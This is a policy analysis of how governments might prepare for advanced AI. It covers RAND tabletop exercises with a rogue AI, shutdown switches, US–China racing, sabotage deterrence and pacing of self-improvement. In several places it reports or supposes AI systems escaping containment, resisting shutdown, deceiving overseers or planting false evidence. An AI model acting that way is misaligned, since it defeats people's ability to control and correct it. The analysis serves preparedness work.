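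**Devising plans to neutralize robots and vehicles** easily qualifies as a no-regret action because planning takes only some staff time. But shutting down every autonomous vehicle would strand passengers and block roads that ambulances need, and the government would need a way to do it. Players discussed shutdown switches, and some thought these would have to be physical parts of the machine because attackers could compromise a switch in software. Anyone who gained control of a switch that stops every car of one make could cause much of the harm the switch was meant to prevent. Two groups that considered building such switches in advance raised concerns about security and civil rights.

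All of this assumes an emergency in which people have already died. That assumption is right for a committee choosing a response, but a government deciding what to build in peacetime also has to consider the possibility that no such attack ever happens. In that case, a shutdown switch would bring risks and no benefit.

### What the players wanted beforehand

In all four runs, players wanted to be able to shut down selected systems instead of all of them, a way to counterattack the AI, backups for critical infrastructure, and a back channel to Beijing. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one data center to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. They also wanted help understanding a rogue AI's possible goals and how to communicate with it.

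Players in only one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the world's telephone and data networks, so officials would need another way to communicate. This may be the most useful observation in the exercise, because without secure communications nobody could coordinate the shutdowns, the backups or the talks with China. The number of groups that raise an idea is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

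Some of the players' requests conflict. They wanted both a back channel for cooperation and ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis, but sending a fleet toward Taiwan as a deterrent could make the back channel much harder to use. Two groups also discussed what to tell the public, and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy robots that might be dangerous. Some thought the threat might justify it, while others feared people would smash machines the country needed for its recovery.

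The requested playbooks cover public messaging, international cooperation, targeted shutdowns, continued AI research for cyber defense, and rules of engagement against an AI. So far they exist only as titles. None of the five is about how to end a shutdown, which is a serious omission because a shutdown order could cut off power or access to medical records.

### How much the exercises can show

The groups in RAND's four runs differed a great deal. Everyone in run 4 was a current or former official, while nine of the 12 players in run 3 were junior analysts. This makes it hard to know whose judgment a finding reflects, but the points that came up in all four runs are somewhat more convincing because quite different people raised them.

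But the runs weren't independent, because players reacted to a scenario and a set of options that RAND had prepared and changed only slightly between runs. RAND mostly recruited people who already worked on AI, had shown an interest in it, or came recommended. Notetakers recorded what the discussion implied as well as what players asked for outright, so some items on the final lists are partly RAND's interpretation. RAND paid for the work partly with gifts from donors who have long worried about AI risks, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, and says donors have no influence over its findings.

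The exercise also had no comparison group. RAND could have given a fifth group the same attack with human hackers behind it throughout. If those players had also asked for backups, secure communications and faster attribution, the rogue AI would have added little to the list of requests. There is reason to suspect they would have, because *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a separate RAND report on how governments should handle AI that can carry out cyberattacks, also recommends more government expertise and more resilient infrastructure. Only the requests for a study of the AI's motives, rules of engagement and perhaps a back channel seem specific to a rogue AI.

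Smith and colleagues plan a rough comparison in which some future players may be able to attribute the attack quickly or may start with better-protected infrastructure. If these players handle the crisis no better than earlier ones, the capability they were given is probably less useful than the earlier players thought. Varying the culprit would also help. AI was responsible in all four runs, and officials who had practiced only that version might be too slow to suspect China in a real attack.

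Another RAND report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), describes ten runs of an exercise with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

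Smith and colleagues and Girven both promised a comparison across scenarios, which could show whether players facing different crises want the same things. RAND doesn't appear to have published it as of early December 2026. The reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift together cover 20 runs, compared with the 52 that Girven had counted a year earlier. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, draw on five tabletop exercises, but combine them with interviews and published research to consider what businesses and civil society can do. Until the comparison appears, RAND's exercises are a good source of ideas about what a government might lack, but weak evidence about which of those things it should pay for first.

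Exercises can also reveal problems that remain unfixed when a real crisis comes. In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated a pandemic beginning in China. Participants were confused about who was in charge, and they found that the country couldn't quickly produce enough protective equipment. Both problems remained when Covid-19 arrived a few months later.

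### What governments have prepared

The clearest legal commitment to plan for AGI is in the US defense authorization act for 2026. The act required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AI futures by April 1, 2026, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, which leaves time for only about four meetings before the report is due.

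Senior defense leaders sit on the committee. According to ETO, the research group behind the database, they must write policies for adopting and governing advanced AI, including systems approaching AGI, and for limiting its risks. They must also study where the technology is going and what adversaries can do with it. This work could produce a sensible strategy and perhaps first drafts of contingency plans, but the duties ETO lists don't explicitly include such plans. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published any account of the committee's meetings. A defense committee would also have trouble planning alone for an emergency in which private companies own most of the computers.

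Congress may add to its duties. According to a summary by LawAI, a legal research group, the drafts of next year's act include provisions on autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities, but none of these is a plan for an AI emergency.

In July, the White House responded to the attack on Hugging Face by monitoring the situation (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). That may have been enough for a breach with limited consequences. On September 29, it issued an executive order on superintelligence and announced an accord with the industry. The vice president presented this as working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

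A new Super Intelligence Force is supposed to put the accord into practice with six leading developers. President Trump chose four officials to lead it, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Force has no statutory authority. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

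In an emergency, the Force would therefore depend on the companies' cooperation or on powers that other agencies already have. Cooperation could work well when a developer knows that its model has escaped and wants help, but much less well if the developer denied responsibility or the model came from a company outside the accord. Still, having senior officials who already know whom to call at six companies is a real improvement on having to find those contacts during a crisis.

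Europe's main proposal is an AGI Preparedness Report. Negele and colleagues want the president of the European Commission to request it from someone with technical credibility and the highest political standing, who would have a small expert team and be free to reach independent conclusions. The report would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can help keep the world stable. Negele and colleagues would like it within six months. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, a similar exercise, took about a year.

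If the Commission had agreed in January 2026 and kept to that deadline, European leaders would have had the report by the time OpenAI's models escaped. The Commission doesn't appear to have ordered one. Even a very good report would only provide a strategy, and governments would still have to write the emergency plans. They would also need to hear about an emergency in time, which is difficult for Europe because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

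No government appears to have published a national plan for losing control of an AI system, though some may have secret ones. Canadian officials have discussed such a case in CIGI's one-day exercise. The nearest equivalent in the United States is the government's 2016 plan for serious cyber incidents, under which the FBI investigates the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security helps victims recover, and the intelligence agencies support both. The plan would suit the opening of Robot Insurgency fairly well, because investigation and recovery can start before anyone knows who is responsible. It would be less useful a week later, when there is nobody to arrest or deter and the government's own computers may be compromised.

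A government without a plan could start with a two-hour exercise for a dozen officials. It could have them suppose that the July attack had hit a hospital network instead of Hugging Face, and ask which of them can legally order the data center to disconnect.

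## Measures that help against a rival but harm if AI is misaligned

In March 2025, Mitre presented five hard national security problems to a US Senate subcommittee, drawing on a paper written with Joel Predd. The problems range from a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that its victim couldn't strike back, to an AGI that resists being turned off. Mitre has also warned that progress on one problem could unintentionally make another worse. For example, a government that rushes to get a wonder weapon first has less time to check that the AI will obey it. The rush is a reversal because it helps in a rivalry scenario but does harm in a misalignment scenario. An action with a reversal can't be no-regret in any scenario set that includes both dangers. The players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise split over such measures according to which danger they feared more.

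### Racing to keep a lead

Sullivan and Feldman think that even a narrow lead could be decisive if superintelligence is possible. A country that built it first could repair its own networks before a rival could attack them. But developers in a hurry may skip safety work.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage offers evidence that competition was already weakening AI companies' safety practices in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had safety policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. In 2023, companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks. More mature testing could explain part of the change. Brundage doubts that it explains all of it, because companies would then have fixed more of the obvious problems before release, such as the flattery of users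 that forced OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o.

This is fairly good evidence about companies competing for customers, but weaker evidence about a race between governments, which could impose stricter tests on their developers or exempt them from testing.

RAND researchers have compared the race between the United States and China to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose that racing alone gains a country 10 points and takes 10 from its rival, and that each country that races also creates a danger that lowers both countries' scores by 6. If both hold back, each scores 0. If only one races, it scores 10 − 6 = 4 and the other scores −16. If both race, the advantages cancel out and the two dangers leave each country with −12. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and score −12 instead of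 0.

With the danger at 12 instead of 6, a country that races alone scores −2, so it would rather hold back. If its rival races, it scores −24 by racing too and −22 by holding back. Strong evidence of misalignment could therefore end the race, but only if both governments believed it. If only the US government believed it, the United States would hold back while China raced.

### Using a lead to buy time

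Supporters of racing can reasonably reply that a country well ahead of its rival can stop to make its AI safe and still finish first. Sullivan and Feldman expect the United States to find such restraint easier when China isn't racing. They suggest that the United States could use even a brief lead to strengthen its defenses and build safeguards against loss of control.

But racing also makes the dangerous AI arrive sooner. Suppose that at the normal pace, American companies would build it in 60 months and China would follow six months later. In a sprint, American companies would build it in 36 months and China would follow 12 months later. The lead would double, but China would have the AI after 48 months instead of 66, so safety researchers would lose 18 months.

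Months with the finished system are probably worth more than earlier ones, because researchers can study the system itself. If each is worth *w* earlier months, the normal pace gives researchers the equivalent of 60 + 6*w* earlier months, and the sprint gives them 36 + 12*w*. The sprint is better for safety only if *w* is more than 4 and the United States uses its whole lead for safety work before deploying the system.

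A company can also lengthen its lead by stopping spies from stealing its model. This leaves its rival further behind without bringing dangerous AI any sooner, so the lead is much more useful for safety than one gained by developing AI faster.

The leader also has to know how far ahead it is. If officials estimate a lead of nine months but think it could be as short as four, a cautious government would use less than four months of it for safety work. The safety problems have to be solvable in that time, and somebody has to be able to tell whether they have been solved, which is getting more difficult as AI becomes harder to monitor.

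Finally, the leader has to be willing to use its lead to slow down, and the Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. The United States began it for fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany had no serious bomb program, but the work continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was one of very few scientists who left. The United States then had a monopoly for four years but failed to agree on international control with the Soviet Union. One wartime project proves little about AI, but a government that justifies a race by promising to slow down later should say beforehand how many months of its lead it will use and who can hold it to that.

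### One national project

In Sullivan and Feldman's World One, where China is racing and catching up is hard, the United States might consider a "Manhattan Project 2.0". The project would combine public money with military secrecy and might use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president broad powers over industry for national defense. Officials would have to choose between a single organization, which is easier to guard, and several competing laboratories, which might get results faster.

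A single organization could also reduce the danger of misalignment. If five companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence, the chance that at least one does is about 23 percent. A single project with a 10 percent chance of losing control would be safer. It would also have less reason to cut corners to beat an American competitor, and officials could stop it with one decision.

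On the other hand, the staff of a single project would have no independent laboratory to check their work against. If they chose a flawed training method, there might be nobody elsewhere with a comparable model to notice. Managers whose whole purpose was to beat China would also be under pressure to dismiss warnings. A single project is therefore better if the main cause of misalignment is haste, and worse if it is an error that another team would have caught. Nobody has run such a project, so there is little evidence on whether haste or uncaught error matters more.

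A single national project might not be secure either. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a project built with existing components could have Chinese devices for spying or sabotage hidden in its data centers. Chip fabrication and packaging take place largely in Taiwan, and moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. Sullivan and Feldman think a single national champion would add little security if rivals could easily copy breakthroughs.

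### Secrecy

Secrecy keeps a rival from copying new methods, but it also reduces the number of people who can find a flaw. If a laboratory discovers that a common training method produces deceptive models and tells nobody, other laboratories will keep using it.

Kreps, who favors a more open race, suggests that states track computing power, allow open audits of hardware and use data centers' energy use as evidence of activity. Gardels, in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, credits direct contact between leaders and arms-control transparency with helping the United States and the Soviet Union avoid a nuclear exchange. But these methods took decades to develop, and counting missiles is easier than judging what a model can do.

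Publishing safety research while keeping capability research secret is difficult because the same work often advances both. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, but it also made language models far more useful as products. A government could still require laboratories to share warnings about specific failures, which would usually reveal much less than a full account of their methods.

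### Rapid military adoption

The history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it, as Mitre told the senators. An army that waits for perfect AI might lose to one that uses adequate AI in planning, targeting and supply.

The harm comes partly from dependence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that militaries will come to rely on AI until switching it off would be too damaging. Suppose a headquarters replaces 200 planners with AI and 20 supervisors. If the supervisors later suspect that the AI is misaligned, they can do only a tenth of the planning themselves, so during a war they would be tempted to leave it running.

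Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. The comparison is with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading worsened a fall of about 9 percent in American share prices, which recovered most of the loss within the hour. Unlike many of the trades, which exchanges canceled afterward, a missile strike can't be undone.

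Mueller, in the same volume, finds strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident. He also thinks AI is unlikely, at least in the near term, to seize military forces on a large scale and start a war. The historical evidence comes from cases in which leaders had hours or days to think, so it is less reassuring about systems that give them only seconds.

Militaries can reduce the harm by first using AI for tasks such as maintenance, where people can correct a mistake, and by regularly practicing without it. These precautions cost money and slow militaries down somewhat, so commanders will be inclined to drop them when a rival seems close.

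### Computers built to survive an attack

Like Rideout, Mazarr would discourage attacks by hiding, dispersing and hardening the computers that run AI. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes this as an alternative to deterrence by sabotage. It also calls for work on alignment and control, but doesn't discuss how protecting the computers might make a misaligned AI harder to shut down.

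Dispersal and automatic recovery help an AI system survive a rival's attack, but they can also make a misaligned AI harder to shut down. Thick walls don't create this problem, because the owner can still get inside. If software moves an AI to a second site whenever the first goes offline, it will do so whether the cause was a missile or an engineer who cut the power. Emergency officials may not know where a hidden site is, and a site with its own power supply will keep running after they disconnect it from the grid.

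Engineers could build chips that stop unless they receive a signed permission every hour. The operator could then shut down every site by withholding permission. But an enemy who blocked the permissions could do the same, so the operator would want several independent sources. A misaligned AI might try to capture each of them. This design still trades some protection against an enemy for a reliable shutdown, but it lets designers choose how much to give up. The operator should practice shutdowns before an emergency, because an untested one may well fail.

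### Threats to sabotage a rival

AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains the reasoning behind MAIM, a proposal for states to deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. A state that builds superintelligence could threaten its rivals if it keeps control of it, and would endanger everyone if it doesn't. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop it in either case, and the threat of sabotage might be enough to do so. MAIM would be unusually valuable if it worked against both dangers, as it is meant to.

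Credible threats of sabotage could deter both sides from starting the riskiest training runs. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that capable states would probably make such threats even if no one recommended it. On this view, the practical task is to stabilize those threats.

Mazarr points out that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to prevent the attack. A developer under threat would therefore have good reasons to rush the last stage of development and hide how close it was, and both would make misalignment more likely. Sabotage by cyberattack could also leave a powerful AI running with nobody watching it, if the attack corrupted a training run or disabled the laboratory's monitoring.

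Retaliation in kind may not deter the attacker either. According to Mueller, a state that is losing the race would gladly give up its own AI projects to destroy the leader's more valuable ones, just as a chess player would trade a rook for the opponent's queen.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States improves its intelligence, keeps investing in AI and makes its society more resilient. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify an attack. He concedes that leaders might behave differently if there were one clear threshold. AI that automates its own research could create such a threshold.

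Governments can't fully pursue both MAIM, which depends on data centers that a rival can disable, and Mazarr's plan, which protects them. As Mueller writes, a state can't maximize both the protection that deters attacks and the vulnerability that reassures its rival.

### Safety measures that a rival could exploit

Other measures help if AI is misaligned but harm a country's position against a rival. A pause, for example, gives researchers time to examine a dangerous model, but a rival that doesn't pause can use the time to catch up.

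Sharing information has a similar drawback. Inspectors who check whether a company is building something dangerous may learn its algorithms and training data, or find weaknesses in its military systems. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, think this makes traditional arms control unsuitable for AI. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel with common standards. One such standard is distinct hardware for military AI, which would let outsiders recognize military systems without inspecting everything else. This would reveal less, but it would leave civilian AI, which could also be misaligned, largely unexamined.

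Shutdown switches resemble the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The locks made it harder for a thief or a rogue officer to use a weapon, but some commanders worried that they would delay a legitimate launch. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because a weapon should always work when leaders order its use and never otherwise. The locks didn't visibly weaken deterrence, which suggests that good design can make the dilemma manageable. However, a switch for military AI would be more vulnerable if an enemy could break into it. Some of RAND's players saw this weakness in software switches for vehicles.

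### A waiting period before AI improves AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) tries to balance the two dangers. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wants the industry to slow down enough to manage the risks, and he proposes limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human help.

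Under the proposed law described by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a company with a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and block models whose safety hadn't kept up with their capabilities. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

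Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. It has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work. This is some evidence that a leading company will give up part of its lead, though it can reverse these decisions.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI, in which case the 14-day waits would total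 84 days.

The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the older model. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research. In a 60-day wait, researchers do work that would have taken 30 days with the new model, so they lose only 30 days. Over six generations, they would lose:

| Length of each wait | Total delay |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 180 days |
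| 90 days | 270 days |

According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If China didn't wait, the legal version could use up most or all of a six-month lead. The 14-day version would use up much less but give safety researchers little extra time. No single length would therefore satisfy both Häggström's criticism and the security objection unless China also slowed down.

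Slowing American AI progress would reduce the US lead over China by less if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, because they would also have less to copy. Amodei wants tighter export controls alongside the slowdown, which could preserve more of the lead. He also wants to coordinate with China on safety, though stricter controls might make Beijing less willing to cooperate.

Other critics object to the source of the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He was responding to Amodei's earlier essay in September, but the criticism still applies. A law would answer part of this objection, because officials could block any company's training runs, including Anthropic's. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to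 Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic, although Parekh recalls that the heads of several competing companies quickly supported the September essay.

Fist and colleagues prefer pacing that begins only when needed. They would set thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. If no company ever crossed a threshold, this approach would weaken a country's position against a rival less than pacing that began regardless. But it depends on measuring the danger in time, and they warn that it will be impossible without preparation now.

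### Measures that help against both dangers

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) aims to turn polarized arguments about AGI into work on concrete strategies. Measures that help against both a rival and a misaligned AI are a natural place to start.

Protecting model weights against theft is probably the best example of a measure that helps both against a rival and if AI is misaligned. It stops a rival's spies and keeps a dangerous model away from people who would run it carelessly. In the government facility that IFP proposes, officials could test the protections against both spies trying to get in and an AI trying to get out.

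Even weight security can do harm in some forms. If strict rules keep outside evaluators and safety researchers away from a model, fewer people will be able to discover that it is misaligned. If a company puts AI agents in charge of security and gives them the access keys, a misaligned AI would have what it needs to escape. Companies can avoid both problems, for instance by giving some outside evaluators security clearance and reserving the most important permissions for people.

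Securing model weights against theft might also make sabotage more attractive to a rival. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to obtain the results by espionage and use them better. With that plan, it would have little reason to attack American laboratories as long as theft remained possible. This is a reason to combine weight security with protection against attack and some reassurance for China, but probably not to leave the weights exposed.

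Mueller also thinks it is clearly desirable to be able to identify who is behind a covert attack, which RAND's players wanted too. This ability would become dangerous if a government connected it to automatic retaliation, because a misaligned AI could then start a war by planting false evidence.

A hotline with China, like the back channel RAND's players wanted, is also useful against both dangers. Amodei credits the White House with taking steps to establish one. The main risk is that officials trust a deceptive message, so they would still need their own intelligence.

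### Adding misalignment to the eight worlds

In World One, Sullivan and Feldman want the United States to work with China to manage the risk of losing control of AI. They suggest an agreement to limit development, though they expect it to be fragile. But none of their three questions is about whether AI does what its developers intend, so an official can test a policy in all eight worlds without testing it against misalignment.

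The invented scores below illustrate how this could happen with rapid military adoption. The top two rows cover the original eight worlds, assuming superintelligence is beneficial. The bottom row adds worlds where it is dangerous.

| | Hard to catch up, China racing | Hard to catch up, China not racing | Easy to catch up, China racing | Easy to catch up, China not racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bounded AI** | 7 (World Five) | 2 (World Six) | 6 (World Seven) | 2 (World Eight) |
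| **Beneficial superintelligence** | 9 (World One) | 3 (World Two) | 7 (World Three) | 3 (World Four) |
| **Dangerous superintelligence** | −20 | −15 | −20 | −15 |

Rapid adoption beats doing nothing in all eight original worlds but fails in all four added ones, so it looks like a no-regret action only if the added worlds are left out. An official who gave World One a single score would have to either assume that the superintelligence was beneficial or average the scores for the two kinds of superintelligence, using a probability that nobody had stated.

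If *d* is the probability that superintelligence is dangerous, adoption in World One has an expected value of 9(1 − *d*) − 20*d*, which is positive only when *d* is below about 31 percent. In World Two, where China isn't racing, the limit is about 17 percent. Officials should therefore accept less risk of misalignment when the rival is less threatening, which requires them to estimate that risk.

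Sullivan and Feldman would put off adding this distinction until superintelligence looked within reach. By then, a government might already have built a national project or made its armed forces dependent on AI, and both would be hard to undo. Adding the distinction now would be safer.

Loss of control may also be a risk in the bounded worlds, where AI falls short of superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman expect officials in World Five to worry less about loss of control and more about misuse, but the OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 were not superintelligent. A government deciding how quickly to give AI access to its weapons should therefore test all 16 combinations.

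## Whether the options differ from one scenario to the next

Advice can change between scenarios in which actions it recommends, or in their intensity, order or direction. The hypothetical river town needs sandbags for a slow rise in the water but sirens for a burst dam. If the river rises higher, it needs more sandbags. With a day's warning, the town can protect its waterworks before moving people out, but with an hour's warning it should move people first. Reversals of direction are the most awkward changes, as when the town should open its sluice gates to drain floodwater but close them against a surge from the sea.

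Scenarios that call for opposite actions are the hardest for an official who has to act before knowing which one will happen. A town that doesn't know which flood is coming can buy both sandbags and sirens if it has the money, and it can add sandbags as the river rises, but it can't open and close the same gate at the same time.

### An overlap measure

A simple way to compare the advice for two scenarios is to divide the number of recommendations they share by the number of distinct recommendations on the two lists together:

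overlap = shared recommendations ÷ distinct recommendations.

If one list has five items, another has four, and three appear on both, there are six distinct items and the overlap is 3 ÷ 6, or 50 percent. Statisticians call this measure the Jaccard index.

The measure only detects whether the lists name different actions. Two lists that both include "export controls" count as agreeing, even if the controls are a total ban in one and a few licenses in the other. The result also depends on how broadly the coder defines an action, so readers need to be able to see the coding.

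### CIGI's five scenarios

Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest policy responses for each of their scenarios. In AI Stall, AI in 2030 is only slightly better than in 2026. In Precarious Precipice, AI is improving fast and is mostly controllable, but a single breakthrough could lead to superintelligence. In Hypercompetition, there are two or more controllable superintelligences. In Hyperpower, there is one controllable superintelligence and a risk of global tyranny. In Rogue ASI, there is at least one superintelligence that nobody controls.

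The table groups their responses into 16 actions. It omits their advice to recognize that a rogue AI is itself the enemy, which is more an outlook than an action.

| Action | AI Stall | Precarious Precipice | Hypercompetition | Hyperpower | Rogue ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread the use of AI | X | X | | | |
| Support displaced workers | X | | | | |
| Defend against misuse, such as cyberattacks and engineered viruses | X | X | | | |
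| Strengthen rules on autonomous weapons | X | | | | |
| Reduce gaps between fast and slow adopters | | X | | | |
| Cooperate to avoid arms races and AI-enabled war | | X | X | | |
| Limit adoption where it creates wider dangers | | X | | | |
| Control research that could lead to dangerous superintelligence | | X | | | X |
| Make superintelligence serve the wider public | | | X | X | |
| Strengthen checks inside AI companies | | | X | X | |
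| Plan an alliance between AI companies | | | X | | |
| Bring AI companies under democratic state control | | | X | | |
| Favor the developer best able to resist takeover by a faction | | | | X | |
| Divide control among rival powers | | | | X | |
| Detect an emerging rogue superintelligence | | | | | X |
| Prepare to contain or destroy it | | | | | X |
| **Total** | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

On average, the ten pairs of scenarios share about 8 percent of their actions, and no action appears under more than two scenarios. AI Stall and Precarious Precipice share two of their eight distinct actions (25 percent), and the two scenarios with controllable superintelligence share two of seven (29 percent). Precarious Precipice also shares one action of eight with Rogue ASI and one of ten with Hypercompetition. The other six pairs, including AI Stall and Rogue ASI, share none.

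Some of the advice also conflicts between scenarios. In Hyperpower, Cass-Beggs and da Mota would favor whichever developer is most likely to resist takeover by a single faction. In Rogue ASI, they want governments to be able to block superintelligence anywhere, if necessary, until there is enough evidence that people can control it. Until then, helping even a well-governed developer could be a mistake.

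The advice on state control differs almost as much between scenarios. In Hypercompetition, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to bring AI companies under democratic control before the companies become strong enough to control governments. In Hyperpower, the government is one of the dangers. A faction that held both the superintelligence and the armed forces could subdue any opposition, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that even well-established constitutions would stop it. They suggest placing the system under an organization that includes rival military powers, since each could threaten to retaliate if another tried to seize it. A government that had nationalized its AI industry to prepare for Hypercompetition would have made this harder to arrange, because it would have to give up a system it already owned.

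### What happens when the lists are pooled

In their executive summary, Cass-Beggs and da Mota add six recommendations from the workshop to their main call to start preparing, but they don't say which scenario each one is for. The recommendations are for governments to guard against AI that helps malicious actors, promote reliable AI, limit the use of AI in some areas, negotiate arms control, build checks and balances, and prevent AGI until a legitimate process has approved it.

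Five of the six match something under Precarious Precipice. The sixth, checks and balances, comes from the two scenarios with controllable superintelligence. An official who read only the summary would get advice that mostly suits one scenario, with no way of knowing that, and would miss the state control of AI companies and the emergency plans.

Pooling also made some advice stronger. The advice for Precarious Precipice is that governments develop the ability to slow or pause work on AGI if they think it necessary. But in the summary, preventing AGI is the default and developers need permission to proceed.

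However, the low overlap between the lists may partly reflect authors' tendency not to repeat themselves when they write five lists in a row. For example, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe protection against cyberattacks and new pathogens as essential at all levels of AI development but list it under only two scenarios. If it were on all five lists, AI Stall and Rogue ASI would share one of seven actions instead of none.

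The eleven "no regrets" actions make the problem larger. They include all four responses to AI Stall, as well as others, such as whistleblower protection, that aren't listed under any scenario. If all eleven belong on every scenario's list, AI Stall would have just those eleven and Rogue ASI would have them plus three of its own, so the overlap would be 11 ÷ 14, or 79 percent.

That is probably too generous. Retraining workers, spreading AI and spreading the skills to use it would all do little against a rogue superintelligence. Without those three actions on the Rogue ASI list, the overlap falls to 8 ÷ 14, or 57 percent. So the overlap for this pair of scenarios could be anywhere from zero to 79 percent, depending on whether a blank cell means "not useful here" or "already mentioned elsewhere".

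Broader categories would also raise the overlap. Four of the five lists call explicitly for international cooperation, and the list for AI Stall includes international rules on weapons. If "make an international agreement" counted as one action, AI Stall and Rogue ASI would share one of six actions. But preparing for one agreement would not make a foreign ministry ready for the other, because a ban on certain weapons needs inspectors who understand drones, while a ban on uncontrollable superintelligence needs inspectors who can get into data centers.

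### Four measures in eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman discuss policy separately for each of their eight worlds. The table shows their advice on four measures in each world. A dash means they give no clear advice.

| World | Export controls | Secrecy or openness | National mobilization | Diffusion abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One:** superintelligence, hard to copy, China racing | Tighten to the limit of what is enforceable | Near-military secrecy | Consider a Manhattan Project | – |
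| **Two:** superintelligence, hard to copy, China not racing | – | Protect models, share securely with allies | Probably unnecessary | Selective |
| **Three:** superintelligence, easy to copy, China racing | Buy time, unless China has its own chips | Keep AI from rogue states and groups | Race defensively | Matters most if China has its own chips |
| **Four:** superintelligence, easy to copy, China not racing | – | Guard against uncontrolled spread | Some case for holding back | Move before China does |
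| **Five:** bounded AI, hard to copy, China racing | Keep, without hindering deployment abroad | Protect models | Long-term industrial policy | Fast |
| **Six:** bounded AI, hard to copy, China not racing | – | Share access, keep critical parts at home | – | Put safety before speed |
| **Seven:** bounded AI, easy to copy, China racing | Less useful, possibly harmful | Release or widely license safe models | Match or exceed China's pace | A core pillar of foreign policy |
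| **Eight:** bounded AI, easy to copy, China not racing | – | Open models probably dominate | Weaker case for public money | The main contest |

Mobilization varies mostly in intensity. Sullivan and Feldman would consider an emergency program in World One, steady industrial policy in World Five, and investment that follows expected revenue in World Eight. A government unsure which world it is in could choose a middle level of spending and adjust it later.

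The advice on diffusion differs more in the order of priorities. In World Five, protecting models still matters, but the top priority is getting American systems into wide use. In World One, the United States has to secure the frontier, and Sullivan and Feldman don't discuss selling AI abroad. In World Six, the United States also spreads its systems, but it can take the time to check that they are safe.

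Export controls appear only in the four worlds where China is racing. They range from essential in World One to possibly harmful in World Seven, where China could copy American technology anyway and the controls could slow the spread of American systems. In World Three, whether the controls are worth keeping depends on why catching up is easy, so officials need to know more than which world they are in.

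The advice on secrecy differs between scenarios. Sullivan and Feldman would treat model weights almost as military secrets in World One but suggest giving safe models away in World Seven. Open release makes sense only where AI is bounded and easy to copy. If superintelligence is possible and easy to copy, as in World Three, they want the United States to work with its allies and even China to keep it from irresponsible actors. Whether China is racing has little effect on how open to be, so an official making that choice can concentrate on whether superintelligence is possible and whether AI is easy to copy.

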